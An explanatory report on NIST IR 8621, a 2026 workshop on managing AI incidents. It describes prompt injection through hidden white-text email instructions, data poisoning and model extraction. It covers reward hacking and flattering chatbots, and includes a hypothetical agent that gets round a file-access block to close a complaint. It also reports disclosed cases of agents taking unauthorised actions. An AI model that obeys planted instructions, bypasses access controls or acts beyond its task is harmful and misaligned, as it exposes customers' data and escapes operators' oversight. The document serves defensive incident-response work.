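# NIST IR 8621: Gaps in How Organisations Manage AI Incidents

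## Computer incident response and how AI changes it

*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026), an internal report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a workshop on what organisations should do when someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or when the system malfunctions. According to a trade press summary, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report identifies gaps in monitoring, evidence collection, access management, incident reporting and vendor contracts.

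NIST is an agency within the US Department of Commerce that writes technical standards and guidelines. It sets minimum security requirements for most federal computer systems. Private firms can choose whether to follow its advice. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) state that use of NIST's current incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, is voluntary for organisations outside government. The "SI" in the title of IR 8621 stands for "super intelligence", a term that an executive order told federal agencies to use for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

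Incident response is the work of preparing for, detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from harmful events in a computer system. Nelson and colleagues count any login or software update as an event, and most events are harmless. An event becomes an incident when it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system without lawful authority, or when it breaks, or is about to break, a law, security policy or acceptable-use rule. This definition, which comes from a 2014 federal statute, is broad, but all seven examples of incidents in their guide involve an attacker.

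### A stolen password in four phases

From August 2012 to April 2025, NIST's main guide to computer incident response was Revision 2 of SP 800-61, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*. It divided the work into four phases, which are easiest to follow through an ordinary case. Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department types a password into a fake login page, and a thief now has it.

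The company prepares before an incident by putting someone in charge of incident response, drawing up contact and on-call lists, and giving staff a way to report anything odd. It records what normal activity on its network looks like so that staff can recognise abnormal activity. It also limits potential damage by giving each account only the access its owner needs, so that the clerk's password opens the invoices but not the payroll. NIST also recommended a "jump kit", a portable case with a laptop, forensic software and blank storage media. The team should keep the kit ready at all times and avoid borrowing from it.

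Detection and analysis begin when the thief tries the password on several systems and one of them logs a string of failed attempts from an unfamiliar computer. NIST calls such a sign an indicator. An organisation can receive thousands or even millions of alerts a day, and many are false. An analyst has to match records from different sources. For example, the firewall log may hold the address the thief came from, while the application log holds the user name. Matching is harder if the clocks on those machines differ by a few minutes, so the guide advises synchronising them. Once the team believes the incident is real, it works out which systems are affected and ranks the incident by its effect on the business, its effect on information and the effort needed to recover. If the person on call does not answer, the caller tries again, waits perhaps 15 minutes and then contacts someone more senior.

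The third phase is containment, eradication and recovery. Suppose the thief has used the password to plant malicious software on the clerk's laptop. The team disconnects the laptop from the network. It copies the machine's state as early as it can, because repairs alter the evidence, and keeps a signed record of everyone who handles the copy. Eradication means deleting the malicious software, disabling the breached account and fixing the weakness that let the thief in. Administrators then restore the laptop from a clean backup, change passwords and often increase logging, because attackers tend to return to targets they have already breached. In practice, the team moves back and forth between this phase and the previous one as it checks whether other machines are infected.

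Post-incident activity is mostly a meeting and a report. Within several days, the people involved go over what happened and when, what information they needed sooner, and which signs they should watch for in future. The report contains a dated chronology and an estimate of the damage, which a prosecutor may want. NIST called this learning one of the most important parts of incident response and the part organisations most often omit. The lessons feed into the next round of preparation, so NIST drew the four phases as a loop.

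### Revision 3 and the six functions

NIST (2025) replaced this guide with Revision 3 on 3 April 2025. Nelson and colleagues explain that the loop suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team of specialists could handle each one on its own, usually in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation cannot wait for one to end before it acts on what it has learned. The details of how to respond also change so often, and differ so much between technologies, that NIST no longer thought it feasible to keep them up to date in one fixed document. Revision 3 therefore concentrates on what an organisation should achieve, and refers readers to online resources for much of the detail on how to achieve it.

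Its structure comes from the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's general catalogue of the results that good security should produce. The framework groups these results under six functions. NIST added the sixth, Govern, in the 2024 version, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision* (2026) notes. The table applies the six functions to the clerk's password.

| Function | What it covers | In the stolen-password case | Phase in the 2012 guide |
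|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, policy, responsibilities | Management settles in advance who may order a system shut down | Preparation |
| Identify | Understanding current risks; improvement | The company knows which systems the clerk's account can reach | Preparation, and the lessons from every later phase |
| Protect | Safeguards | Login requires a second check besides the password | Preparation |
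| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | An analyst connects the failed logins with the clerk's account | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | Acting on a detected incident | The team disables the account and disconnects the laptop | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | Restoring what the incident affected | Administrators rebuild the laptop | Containment, eradication and recovery |

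Post-incident activity is no longer a separate phase. It is now Improvement, a category within Identify that collects lessons from all six functions at any time, including during an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response, while Govern, Identify and Protect are broader and support it. Nelson and colleagues rate each of the framework's entries as a high, medium or low priority for incident response. For example, having a written security policy is a high priority, and it should include a policy for incidents.

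This changes who does the work and when, more than what a responder does during an incident. Someone still has to notice the theft, cut off the thief and repair the damage, in roughly that order, and NIST lets organisations keep whichever model suits them. Revision 3 lists AI, along with privacy, safety and reputation, among the other risks that should inform decisions about an incident.

### An AI agent in the clerk's job

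Now suppose the company gives the clerk's routine work to an AI agent. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act by itself towards a specified goal. An agent typically consists of at least one generative model and software that gives the model tools. The company's agent reads suppliers' emails, checks each invoice against the order and schedules the payment.

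To do that, the agent has to sign in to several systems. A non-human identity is an account, key or token that lets software sign in and act with no person present. The agent uses one, a token, to open the accounts mailbox, and it will need others for the order database and the payment system.

Telemetry is the records a system automatically produces about its own activity, such as a mail server's entry showing that a particular access token opened a particular mailbox at 03:00. Ordinary telemetry shows what an AI agent did. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop also wanted "reasoning-layer" telemetry, which records what the model was given, what it wrote while working and which tools it called.

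Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system acts on them. Raunak and Cihon (2026) list it first among their examples of attacks on AI in *AI Incident Management*, the slides NIST used to open the workshop. A thief might email a company a line of white text on a white background, with instructions to forward the last hundred invoices to the thief's address. A human clerk wouldn't see the line, but an AI agent processing the email would read it and may treat it as part of the job.

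### Where the older model strains

The thief with the password left failed logins from a strange computer, and then malicious software that a scanner might recognise by its signature, a stored pattern of an earlier attack. The thief with the email needs neither, because the agent signs in with its own valid token from its usual server, opens mail it is supposed to open, and sends a message, which is also one of its tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, the report found that monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised actions. Detection was already difficult before AI agents; NIST wrote in 2012 that some incidents are almost impossible to detect. A hundred invoices sent to an unknown address would still appear in the mail log, where an alert analyst could find them, but the log would show only that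 the agent sent them. The reason would be in the email and in any record the company had kept of the model's work.

Agents are also harder to isolate. Disconnecting a laptop works when the trouble is on the laptop, but an agent's reach consists largely of permissions at other services. A token remains valid at the mail provider after somebody unplugs the server that was using it, so a thief who has copied the token can keep using it. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the company may have no machine to unplug. ExecutiveGov reports the workshop's conclusion that isolating a single host may not be enough, and that containment based on authorisation needs more attention. This means taking away what the agent is permitted to do, for example by revoking its credentials. The 2012 guide already included disabling a breached account, and warned that disconnecting a machine does not guarantee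 an end to the damage. With agents, there are more permissions to revoke, and it is harder for the team to be sure it has found them all.

Investigators then want to know why the incident happened. With conventional malicious software, they can run a copy on a spare machine and watch what it does, and the 2012 guide lists spare workstations for this purpose. An AI agent is harder to test this way because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The same email may lead the agent to forward the invoices on Tuesday and ignore the instruction on Wednesday, and the vendor may have updated the model in the meantime. The workshop's participants also noted that outputs can differ under similar conditions, which may make an incident hard to reproduce. A team could still send the email to a copy of the agent fifty times to learn how often the trick works. That would show how vulnerable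 the agent is, but the team would need records from the time to establish what happened on Tuesday.

The last assumption is that people can respond quickly enough. A 15-minute wait before the next phone call is reasonable if the thief is a person working by hand, but an agent can forward a hundred invoices in far less time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Antivirus software has long blocked infections without human approval, but blocking a known virus takes little judgement. Deciding whether an agent's odd payment is an error, an attack or a legitimate exception takes more, and a company that lets software decide has to accept that it will sometimes stop legitimate work. The 2012 advice to settle containment strategies before an incident looks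 more useful here than it did for the laptop.

The six functions still apply, because a company with an agent still needs to detect, respond and recover. Raunak and Cihon showed Revision 3's life cycle on a slide and asked, without answering, whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether the resulting incidents are any different. IR 8621 goes further. In a sentence that MeriTalk quotes, NIST concludes that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI".

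### The instruction to NIST

NIST took up the question because the White House had told it to. On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration issued its AI Action Plan, a list of policies mostly addressed to federal agencies. The text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University. In a short passage on incident response, the administration argues that AI is spreading and systems may fail, so the government should plan to keep the effects on critical services and infrastructure small. To do this, the government should promote including AI in existing incident response doctrine in both the public and private sectors.

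The plan recommends three actions. First, NIST, including its AI centre CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks, best practices and the technical equipment of response teams take account of AI. The plan's example of equipment is the "fly-away kit", which is similar to the jump kit of 2012. Second, CISA's playbooks, the step-by-step procedures that federal agencies use in an incident, are to cover AI systems and require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI, among others as appropriate. Third, the defence, homeland security and intelligence authorities are to encourage the responsible sharing of information about weaknesses in AI systems.

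The passage sets no deadline and places no duty on private companies. It also treats AI as an addition to existing doctrine, which is a reasonable starting point if the four assumptions need only adjustment, but a poor one if they no longer hold. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which seriously hampers anyone trying to establish the cause of an incident. At the May 2026 workshop, NIST began carrying out the instruction by consulting the people who handle such incidents.

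## The May 2026 workshop and the report it produced

NIST held the workshop on 14 May 2026 at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, with several speakers joining by video. More than 400 people took part, from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society. NIST had invited AI developers, incident responders and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to describe how they handle AI incidents and where existing guidance falls short.

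### The programme

Raunak and Cihon opened the day by dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, and the two main sessions followed this split. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), all three speakers on attacks came from companies. Kyriakos Lambros directs AI standards and governance at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. James Perry leads incident response at the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, and presented a draft method for investigating attacks on AI. Robert Saul runs a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that helps customers respond to incidents around the clock. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) said that the fastest teams have prepared better in three areas: the accounts their AI systems use, the records they collect in advance, and decisions about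 containment. He said these teams do not have more tools or people.

The session on misuse and malfunction covered more varied topics. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, looked back on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, explained how Google's crisis staff handle incidents with generative AI, such as people using it to make fake nude images. The third talk was *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Chris Meserole, wanted people to stop treating the three activities in the title as one. The Forum defines sharing as a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn, reporting as formal notice to an authority after an incident, and response as containing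 the incident and recovering from it.

Six short talks after lunch covered existing guidance. In *AI-IRS*, Nimura (2026) presented the Japan AI Safety Institute's way of extending cybersecurity response to AI. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity. Turri found that the AI records often rely on second-hand accounts and leave out basic information about the systems involved.

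Sanjay Rekhi, a co-author of NIST's current response guide, then moderated an hour-long panel on who is responsible for what when an AI agent is involved in an incident. The final agenda lists four panellists: Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Apostol Vassilev of NIST; Mikel Rodriguez of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government; and Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. NIST's web page also lists Madhu Srikumar of the Partnership on AI. Vassilev has proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every attacker who keeps adapting the prompts, which is a good reason to plan for their failure. None of the four on the agenda represented one of the largest model developers or an ordinary company using someone else's agent, although such companies carry much of the responsibility under discussion.

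The other participants could contribute mainly in four hour-long breakout groups, two on attacks and two on misuse and malfunction. The moderators then had 20 minutes to report back. If all 400 people had stayed and split evenly, each group would have had about 100 members, with about 36 seconds for each person to speak.

### Five gaps, and Thompson's four

NIST published IR 8621 on 2 November, five and a half months after the workshop. According to ExecutiveGov, the report summarises recommendations from the presentations, the panel and the breakout groups. NIST says it covers participants' views on current practice, existing guidelines, gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organisations involved. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA had already issued voluntary practices for incidents in AI training, which ExecutiveGov says build on the workshop.

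ExecutiveGov's account of the findings lists five gaps in how organisations manage AI incidents. Ordinary monitoring can miss what happens inside an AI system. Investigators may lack the evidence to reconstruct an incident. Organisations have too little control over the accounts and permissions that AI agents use. They also lack common formats and terms for reporting incidents. Finally, their contracts may not require vendors to notify them of an incident or hand over the records they need.

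The keynote speaker had offered NIST a different list that morning. Neil Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies progress in computing and AI. Thompson, in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, named four areas in which NIST might help:

- **Definitions.** What should count as an AI incident, a hazard or a near miss?
- **Reporting.** How can the field get beyond voluntary disclosure and media reports, and collect data good enough to predict trends?
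- **Preparedness.** How can organisations get ready for more serious failures, misuse and AI agents, and learn from incidents as risks change?
- **Coordination and responsibility.** Who should act when an incident involves several companies, and when should they share information or investigate together?

Thompson's list and the report's both include reporting, and Thompson's question about who should act is close to the report's concern with vendors. Thompson's list leaves out monitoring, evidence and access, which the practitioners in the next session raised. The difference probably reflects their work. Thompson studies AI risk across whole economies, where the obvious obstacle is a lack of good data, while incident responders need specific details, such as which account to disable.

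Thompson's case for urgency rests on a survey of more than 270 experts, who judged how likely various AI risks were to cause harm between 2025 and 2030. The three risks they ranked highest were the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and competition that leads companies to cut corners. They put the chance of a severe or worse outcome from each at 30 to 50%, with "severe" defined as starting at roughly a hundred deaths or $100 million in losses. These forecasts give little evidence of where incident response now fails. Thompson's team has also searched some 13,000 public company documents to see which risks businesses say they address, and wants to survey the businesses about what they do in private.

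### Does the old response cycle still apply?

Participants at the workshop disagreed most over how much of the existing approach to keep. In the abstract that NIST published, Lambros thinks the classical life cycle still applies, but that each phase has a weakness that AI agents make worse. Lambros complains that most advice is either to treat AI as ordinary IT that the existing plan covers or to start again with a new model, and thinks both are wrong.

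Detection now depends on signs in the model's reasoning. Containment used to isolate parts of a network, but now has to restrict what an agent is authorised to do. Recovery has to produce evidence for the people who govern the system, as well as repaired software. Forensic work fails unless the organisation has recorded, before the incident, what it would need to reproduce the model's behaviour. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), published on Lambros's website two months before the workshop, gives an idea of what such a record contains: the prompt, the model's version and settings, the documents it retrieved, its tool calls and the contents of its memory. The next request may overwrite several of these. The playbook advises organisations with a plan based on NIST's not to "fork" it into a separate version.

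Saul's abstract is more conservative in tone, describing AI incident response as the same planning cycle applied to new assets, people and kinds of failure, and "not a new discipline". But Saul writes that each phase needs rethinking. To contain an incident, a team may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, going back to an earlier version of the model, and cutting off a store of documents that other systems depend on. Recovery needs the data scientists who built the model, and they may never have taken part in an incident response.

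The first half of the sentence in IR 8621, about life cycles that "may fracture or be incomplete", sounds like a rejection of this view. It is closer to the position of Perry, who writes in an abstract that traditional methods were not designed for AI infrastructure, which is short-lived, complicated and often unlogged. But in the second half, as MeriTalk quotes it, NIST makes updating incident response a priority, and the agency plans to revise SP 800-61 rather than start again.

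Part of the dispute concerns the four-phase cycle in NIST's 2012 guide. NIST replaced that guide 13 months before the workshop and no longer prescribes the cycle, but still allows it. Saul's abstract lists the four phases. RockCyber acknowledges the replacement but keeps the phases because auditors and staff expect them.

For attacks on AI systems, Lambros and the report differ mostly in emphasis. A company that followed either would do much the same things: keep its plan, record more of what its models do, and prepare to revoke an agent's permissions.

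The difference is larger when there has been no attack. Lambros and Saul were speaking in the session on attacks, but the report also covers misuse and malfunction. One of Raunak and Cihon's examples of malfunction is a chatbot that flatters its users and encourages their delusions. There is no breached account to disable, and restoring the chatbot from a backup would restore the fault. Someone still has to notice the problem, stop it and repair the system, so the phases loosely apply. But a security team's plan may not say how to do this or whose job it is, so "incomplete" seems a fair description. RockCyber points out that CISA's playbook for sharing information about AI security leaves out risks to life, health, property and the environment, which organisations have to handle through their own safety procedures.

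Such cases may well be the majority. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) cited a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents that the media had reported since 1988, 95% of which involved no attacker. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The analysis predates today's AI agents and would miss any attack that the victim kept quiet. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a more recent forecast by Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of internal policy or misguided AI behaviour rather than malicious attacks.

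Speed could also break the cycle, and none of Lambros's four cracks covers it. Porter argues that traditional response "no longer scales", because an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. RockCyber still wants a person to decide on containment, since a fully automatic system would need to be about 99% confident to avoid shutting down something critical by mistake. Zenity suggests a compromise in which software acts at once in clear cases and passes ambiguous ones to a human. This works if most fast incidents are clear. If many are ambiguous, the cycle will fracture, as some people expect, even with better logs and better control of permissions.

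In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Alex Nelson, who also co-wrote the current guide, separated incidents in which AI is the victim from those in which it deceives someone or multiplies the efforts of an attacker or defender. Only the first kind meets the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. If a thief uses AI only to write a better phishing email, the company that receives it may need no new guidance. Nelson therefore asked the audience for examples of incidents that would justify changing the guide. Such examples are a better test than arguing over whether a cycle has cracked or fractured, because a concrete case shows which instruction is missing.

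### How much the report can prove

IR 8621 belongs to NIST's series of internal reports, which includes other workshop summaries. One of these, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), sets out the main themes discussed at an earlier event. Such reports contain informed opinion, not instructions for organisations or measurements of how common each gap is.

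Measuring that would be difficult. McGregor's collection of 6,173 reports is large, but Thompson warned that most harm from AI never gets reported. Even a complete count would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because use is growing too. McGregor's example was self-driving cars, which are becoming more common but also safer per mile. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how much people use a system as well as how often it causes harm. McGregor thinks estimating incident trends is currently possible but "super hard".

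The report's priorities also depend on who spoke at the workshop. Many of the recommendations ExecutiveGov lists match particular talks, sometimes almost word for word.

| Recommendation in the report | Speakers who made a similar point |
|---|---|
| Reasoning-layer telemetry | Lambros, Saul |
| Governance of non-human identities | Saul |
| Containment based on an agent's authorisation | Lambros |
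| Better preservation of evidence | Lambros, Perry, Saul |
| Rehearsals of AI agent failures | Saul |
| Common formats for records and reports | McGregor, Turri |
| Consistent terms for classifying incidents | McGregor, Thompson |
| Coordinated information sharing | Frontier Model Forum, Thompson |
| Contract clauses on notification, audits and evidence | No clear match; perhaps the panel or breakout groups |

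"Non-human identity governance" is the first item on Saul's list of three, and Lambros's abstract contains both "reasoning layer" and "authorization scope". This overlap is natural in a workshop summary, but it means the report is not independent confirmation of what the speakers said. If Saul is wrong about how often companies lose track of their AI systems' accounts, the report may well contain the same mistake.

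Several of these speakers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Zenity has raised $125 million to secure AI agents, CrowdStrike charges for investigating breaches, and AWS rents out the computing on which many AI systems run. Firms that sell monitoring tend to notice where it is missing. Still, some of the advice runs against that interest. Saul told customers that more tools were not the answer, and Lambros told them to keep the plan they had.

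The practitioners also know things that outsiders cannot easily find out. Perry's and Saul's teams work on incidents that companies often keep private. Kumakaw has worked on crises at Apple, Meta and Google, including Meta's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data. Saul says that customers improvise containment, and that it sometimes does more damage than the attacker. Even without a figure, this is good evidence that the problem exists, though weak evidence of how common it is.

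Companies may also skew the picture by discussing some kinds of incident more readily than others. McGregor observed that they readily cooperate on security because they all benefit from knowing about new attacks. Accidents are more awkward to discuss, since a record that helps a company improve its product can also help someone sue it. Participants in a voluntary workshop will therefore tend to say more about attacks than about malfunctions, which may partly explain why so many of the report's technical recommendations come from the session on attacks.

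NIST already favoured updating its existing guidance when it raised the question. The AI Action Plan had set the agency its task, and Raunak and Cihon asked about existing guidance on one slide and proposed updating it on the next. The report's conclusion that updating is a priority therefore adds little to the case for an update. Its findings on what an update should contain are more useful, because the participants had more influence over them.

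The speakers differed on at least one of these points. Turri recommended a federal database of AI incidents with mandatory disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum warned against reporting deadlines too short for a thorough analysis, and against rules under which sharing information would accidentally create a duty to report. ExecutiveGov's list of recommendations includes common formats and ways to share information, which both could accept, but not mandatory disclosure.

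## What counts as an AI incident

A common reporting format is of limited use until organisations agree on which events to report. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, wrote in a July 2025 guide that nobody had produced a widely accepted definition of an AI incident and that no authoritative government body had issued one (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). Several definitions now exist, some still in draft, but they differ on whether an incident requires actual harm and whether its cause matters.

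### NIST's two categories

Raunak and Cihon defined two categories of incident by the role AI plays. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone attacks the AI system. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI system causes harm because someone misuses it or because it malfunctions.

The working definition of the first category comes from a CISA playbook and adapts the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident to AI. It covers actual or imminent danger to an AI system, to other systems it enables or creates, and to information stored on any of them. Besides prompt injection, the examples include stealing a model, breaking into the cloud servers it runs on, and corrupting the data it learns from (data poisoning). They also include membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

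The second definition is shorter and covers cases in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. NIST may limit it to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a person who uses a model to help make a bioweapon, and a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Their examples of malfunctions include false statements, failures in critical infrastructure and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted.

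Under the first definition, an attack is an incident as soon as the danger is imminent, but under the second, a malfunction is an incident only once it has caused harm. For example, if a hidden instruction makes an agent attach a customer's file to an email, that is an incident even if a filter blocks the email. An agent that attaches the wrong file by mistake has not caused an incident if the filter blocks the email.

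Some cases belong in both categories. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to write malicious software has attacked its safeguards to misuse it. This is common, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Other cases fit neither label well. Hoffmann describes a gunfire detection system that Chicago's police introduced in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers became slower to reach emergency callers. Hoffmann calls this "integration harm", meaning harm from a system that works as intended but in an unsuitable setting. NIST's working definition would cover it, since the use of the system caused harm, but "misuse or malfunction" doesn't describe it. By the time IR 8621 appeared, NIST was describing the second category as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended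 actions". The addition covers agents that do something nobody asked for, but it still doesn't cover the Chicago case.

### Four other definitions

At the workshop, Garris presented a draft international standard on what an AI incident report should contain (*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm". A note adds that this includes near misses. The definition doesn't mention attackers or any other cause. It is the broadest of the definitions compared here, and probably too broad to be a reporting rule by itself, because almost any error by an AI system could result in harm. The draft leaves others to decide which incidents an organisation must report, and to whom. Garris, who edits the draft, gave a target date of October 2027.

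Brennen's guidebook for In-Q-Tel defines an AI incident as an event that arises from "undesirable or unexpected behavior" of an AI system and directly or indirectly causes immediate or potential harm to people or property. Incidents can be intentional or unintentional, but the definition fits malfunctions better than attacks. For example, the guidebook's list of intentional incidents includes model extraction, in which someone copies a model by asking it a great many questions. The model may behave exactly as its developers expect throughout the attack.

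Google's crisis staff sort incidents into three groups, Kumakaw explained. Cybersecurity incidents threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any product. AI incidents concern a model's output and logic, as when it invents facts or someone uses it to produce misinformation. "AI-connected cyber incidents" are cybersecurity incidents in which AI multiplies a traditional threat. Kumakaw's examples are automated phishing, prompt injection and the theft of data through email tools. NIST would separate phishing from prompt injection, because AI is the attacker's tool in the first and the target in the second. Google's grouping makes more sense as a guide to which staff to call, since both need security expertise.

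The fourth definition is the narrowest. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined an "SI control incident" in their voluntary practices for AI training and evaluation, although the definition also covers agents in ordinary use. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. These measures can be implicit. The incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies separately define a near miss as an occurrence that stopped short of such an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

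"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A footnote therefore excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. A control incident may also have nothing to do with computer security, such as when an agent moves machinery or makes a payment without authorisation.

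TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, criticises this exclusion. It counts roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. The criticism is fair from the victim's side, because the damage is the same whether or not an attacker instructed the agent. But prompt injection already counts as a cybersecurity incident. The new term covers cases where the agent itself departed from its task, which need a different investigation.

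The exclusion could matter more once people use the term outside the document. Writing in the National Law Review, the lawyer Frances Green expects it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties demand in lawsuits. If a contract requires a vendor to report only "SI control incidents", the customer may not hear about a successful prompt injection.

### One leak with three causes

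Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers. One afternoon, the agent emails a customer's name, address and order history to a stranger. There are three possible explanations:

- **(a) A planted instruction.** The stranger hid a line in a complaint telling the agent to send the customer's file.
- **(b) A misread request.** The stranger asked for their own file, and the agent confused them with a customer of the same name.
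- **(c) An uninstructed shortcut.** The stranger asked where a missing parcel had gone. The shop blocks the agent from opening other customers' files, but the agent found a way round the block, discovered that a neighbour had the parcel, and sent the neighbour's file so that it could close the complaint.

The victim loses the same privacy in each case, but the definitions classify the leak differently.

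| Definition | (a) Planted instruction | (b) Misread request | (c) Uninstructed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's two categories | Attack on AI | Malfunction | Malfunction or unintended action |
| Draft ISO/IEC 25870 | AI incident | AI incident | AI incident |
| In-Q-Tel | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Google | AI-connected cyber incident | AI incident | AI incident, perhaps also a cybersecurity incident |
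| SI control incident | No | Doubtful | Yes, if significant |

Some of these entries are debatable, such as the misread request's classification as a control incident. Nobody told the agent to send that file, but answering requests for files was its job. A mistake made while doing an assigned task may not "compromise" a policy in the sense the agencies intended.

NIST's categories also have a gap. Raunak and Cihon describe the first as "adversarial" compromise of AI's security properties, which excludes (b) and (c) because they have no adversary. They describe the second as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". Read strictly, this could exclude (b) and (c) too, because the harm in this example is a loss of confidentiality, which is a security property. NIST presumably means the second category to include them, since it lists malfunctions as examples, but the final wording should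 make this clear.

The cause also affects who needs to respond. If someone planted an instruction, the security team searches for other messages from the same attacker and checks what else the agent sent. If the agent misread a request, the people who built it need to change how it identifies customers, then look for other customers who share a name. If the agent took a shortcut around a block, both groups need to respond, and probably the model's developer too, because other agents running on the same model may find the same shortcut.

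The choice of definition also changes the totals. If 300 such leaks happened in a year, 100 from each cause, a count of attacks on AI would include 100. If all the shortcuts were significant, a count of control incidents would include between 100 and 200, depending on how the counter treated honest mistakes. A count using the draft ISO/IEC definition would include all 300. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the number of AI incidents.

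### Before anyone knows the cause

On the first day, the shop may know only that a stranger has the file and that the agent sent it. Brennen warns that finding the cause can take weeks because AI systems are so complicated. Of these definitions, only the draft ISO/IEC one lets the shop fully classify the leak that day, since it is based on harm rather than cause. Under In-Q-Tel's definition, the shop can call the leak an incident but can't yet say whether it was intentional. Under NIST's and Google's schemes, the shop has to guess the category.

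If the shop mistakes an attack for a malfunction and hands the leak to the product team, the attacker may have several more days to send messages. If it wrongly assumes an attack, the security team may spend those days looking for an intruder while the agent keeps confusing customers who share a name. Brennen proposes giving every AI system a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it, describing what to do with the system while people look for the cause of an incident. The shop's plan might be to stop the agent from sending files but let it keep answering questions about opening hours.

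NIST is considering the same split for its revised incident response guide. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. This split makes sense once investigators understand what happened, because the two kinds of incident need different repairs. But someone at the shop who opens the guide on the first afternoon of an incident won't know which part to read, so both parts should start with the same steps. The shop should also be able to change the category later without starting a new case.

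### What press reports show about causes

In a 2021 analysis, In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI made an early attempt to measure how often each kind of cause occurs. They found that 95% of 169 incidents had no attacker, which leaves eight or nine attacks between 1988 and 2021. In-Q-Tel's examples of unintentional causes included discrimination, user error, unauthorised decisions and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on.

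The period ended before ChatGPT's release in 2022, at a time when few people had access to a system that could write a convincing scam or imitate a relative's voice.

Hoffmann's newer breakdown divides the causes of incidents more finely. The intentional causes are harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional causes are AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm. In one failure of oversight, voice recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as possible cheating. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas as a result.

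Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, the public catalogue that McGregor described at the workshop. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other cause, and most cases were unintentional. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI model or built one to do harm, because outsiders rarely learn which model was involved. Most of the attacks on AI systems in the database were experiments by researchers and harmed nobody.

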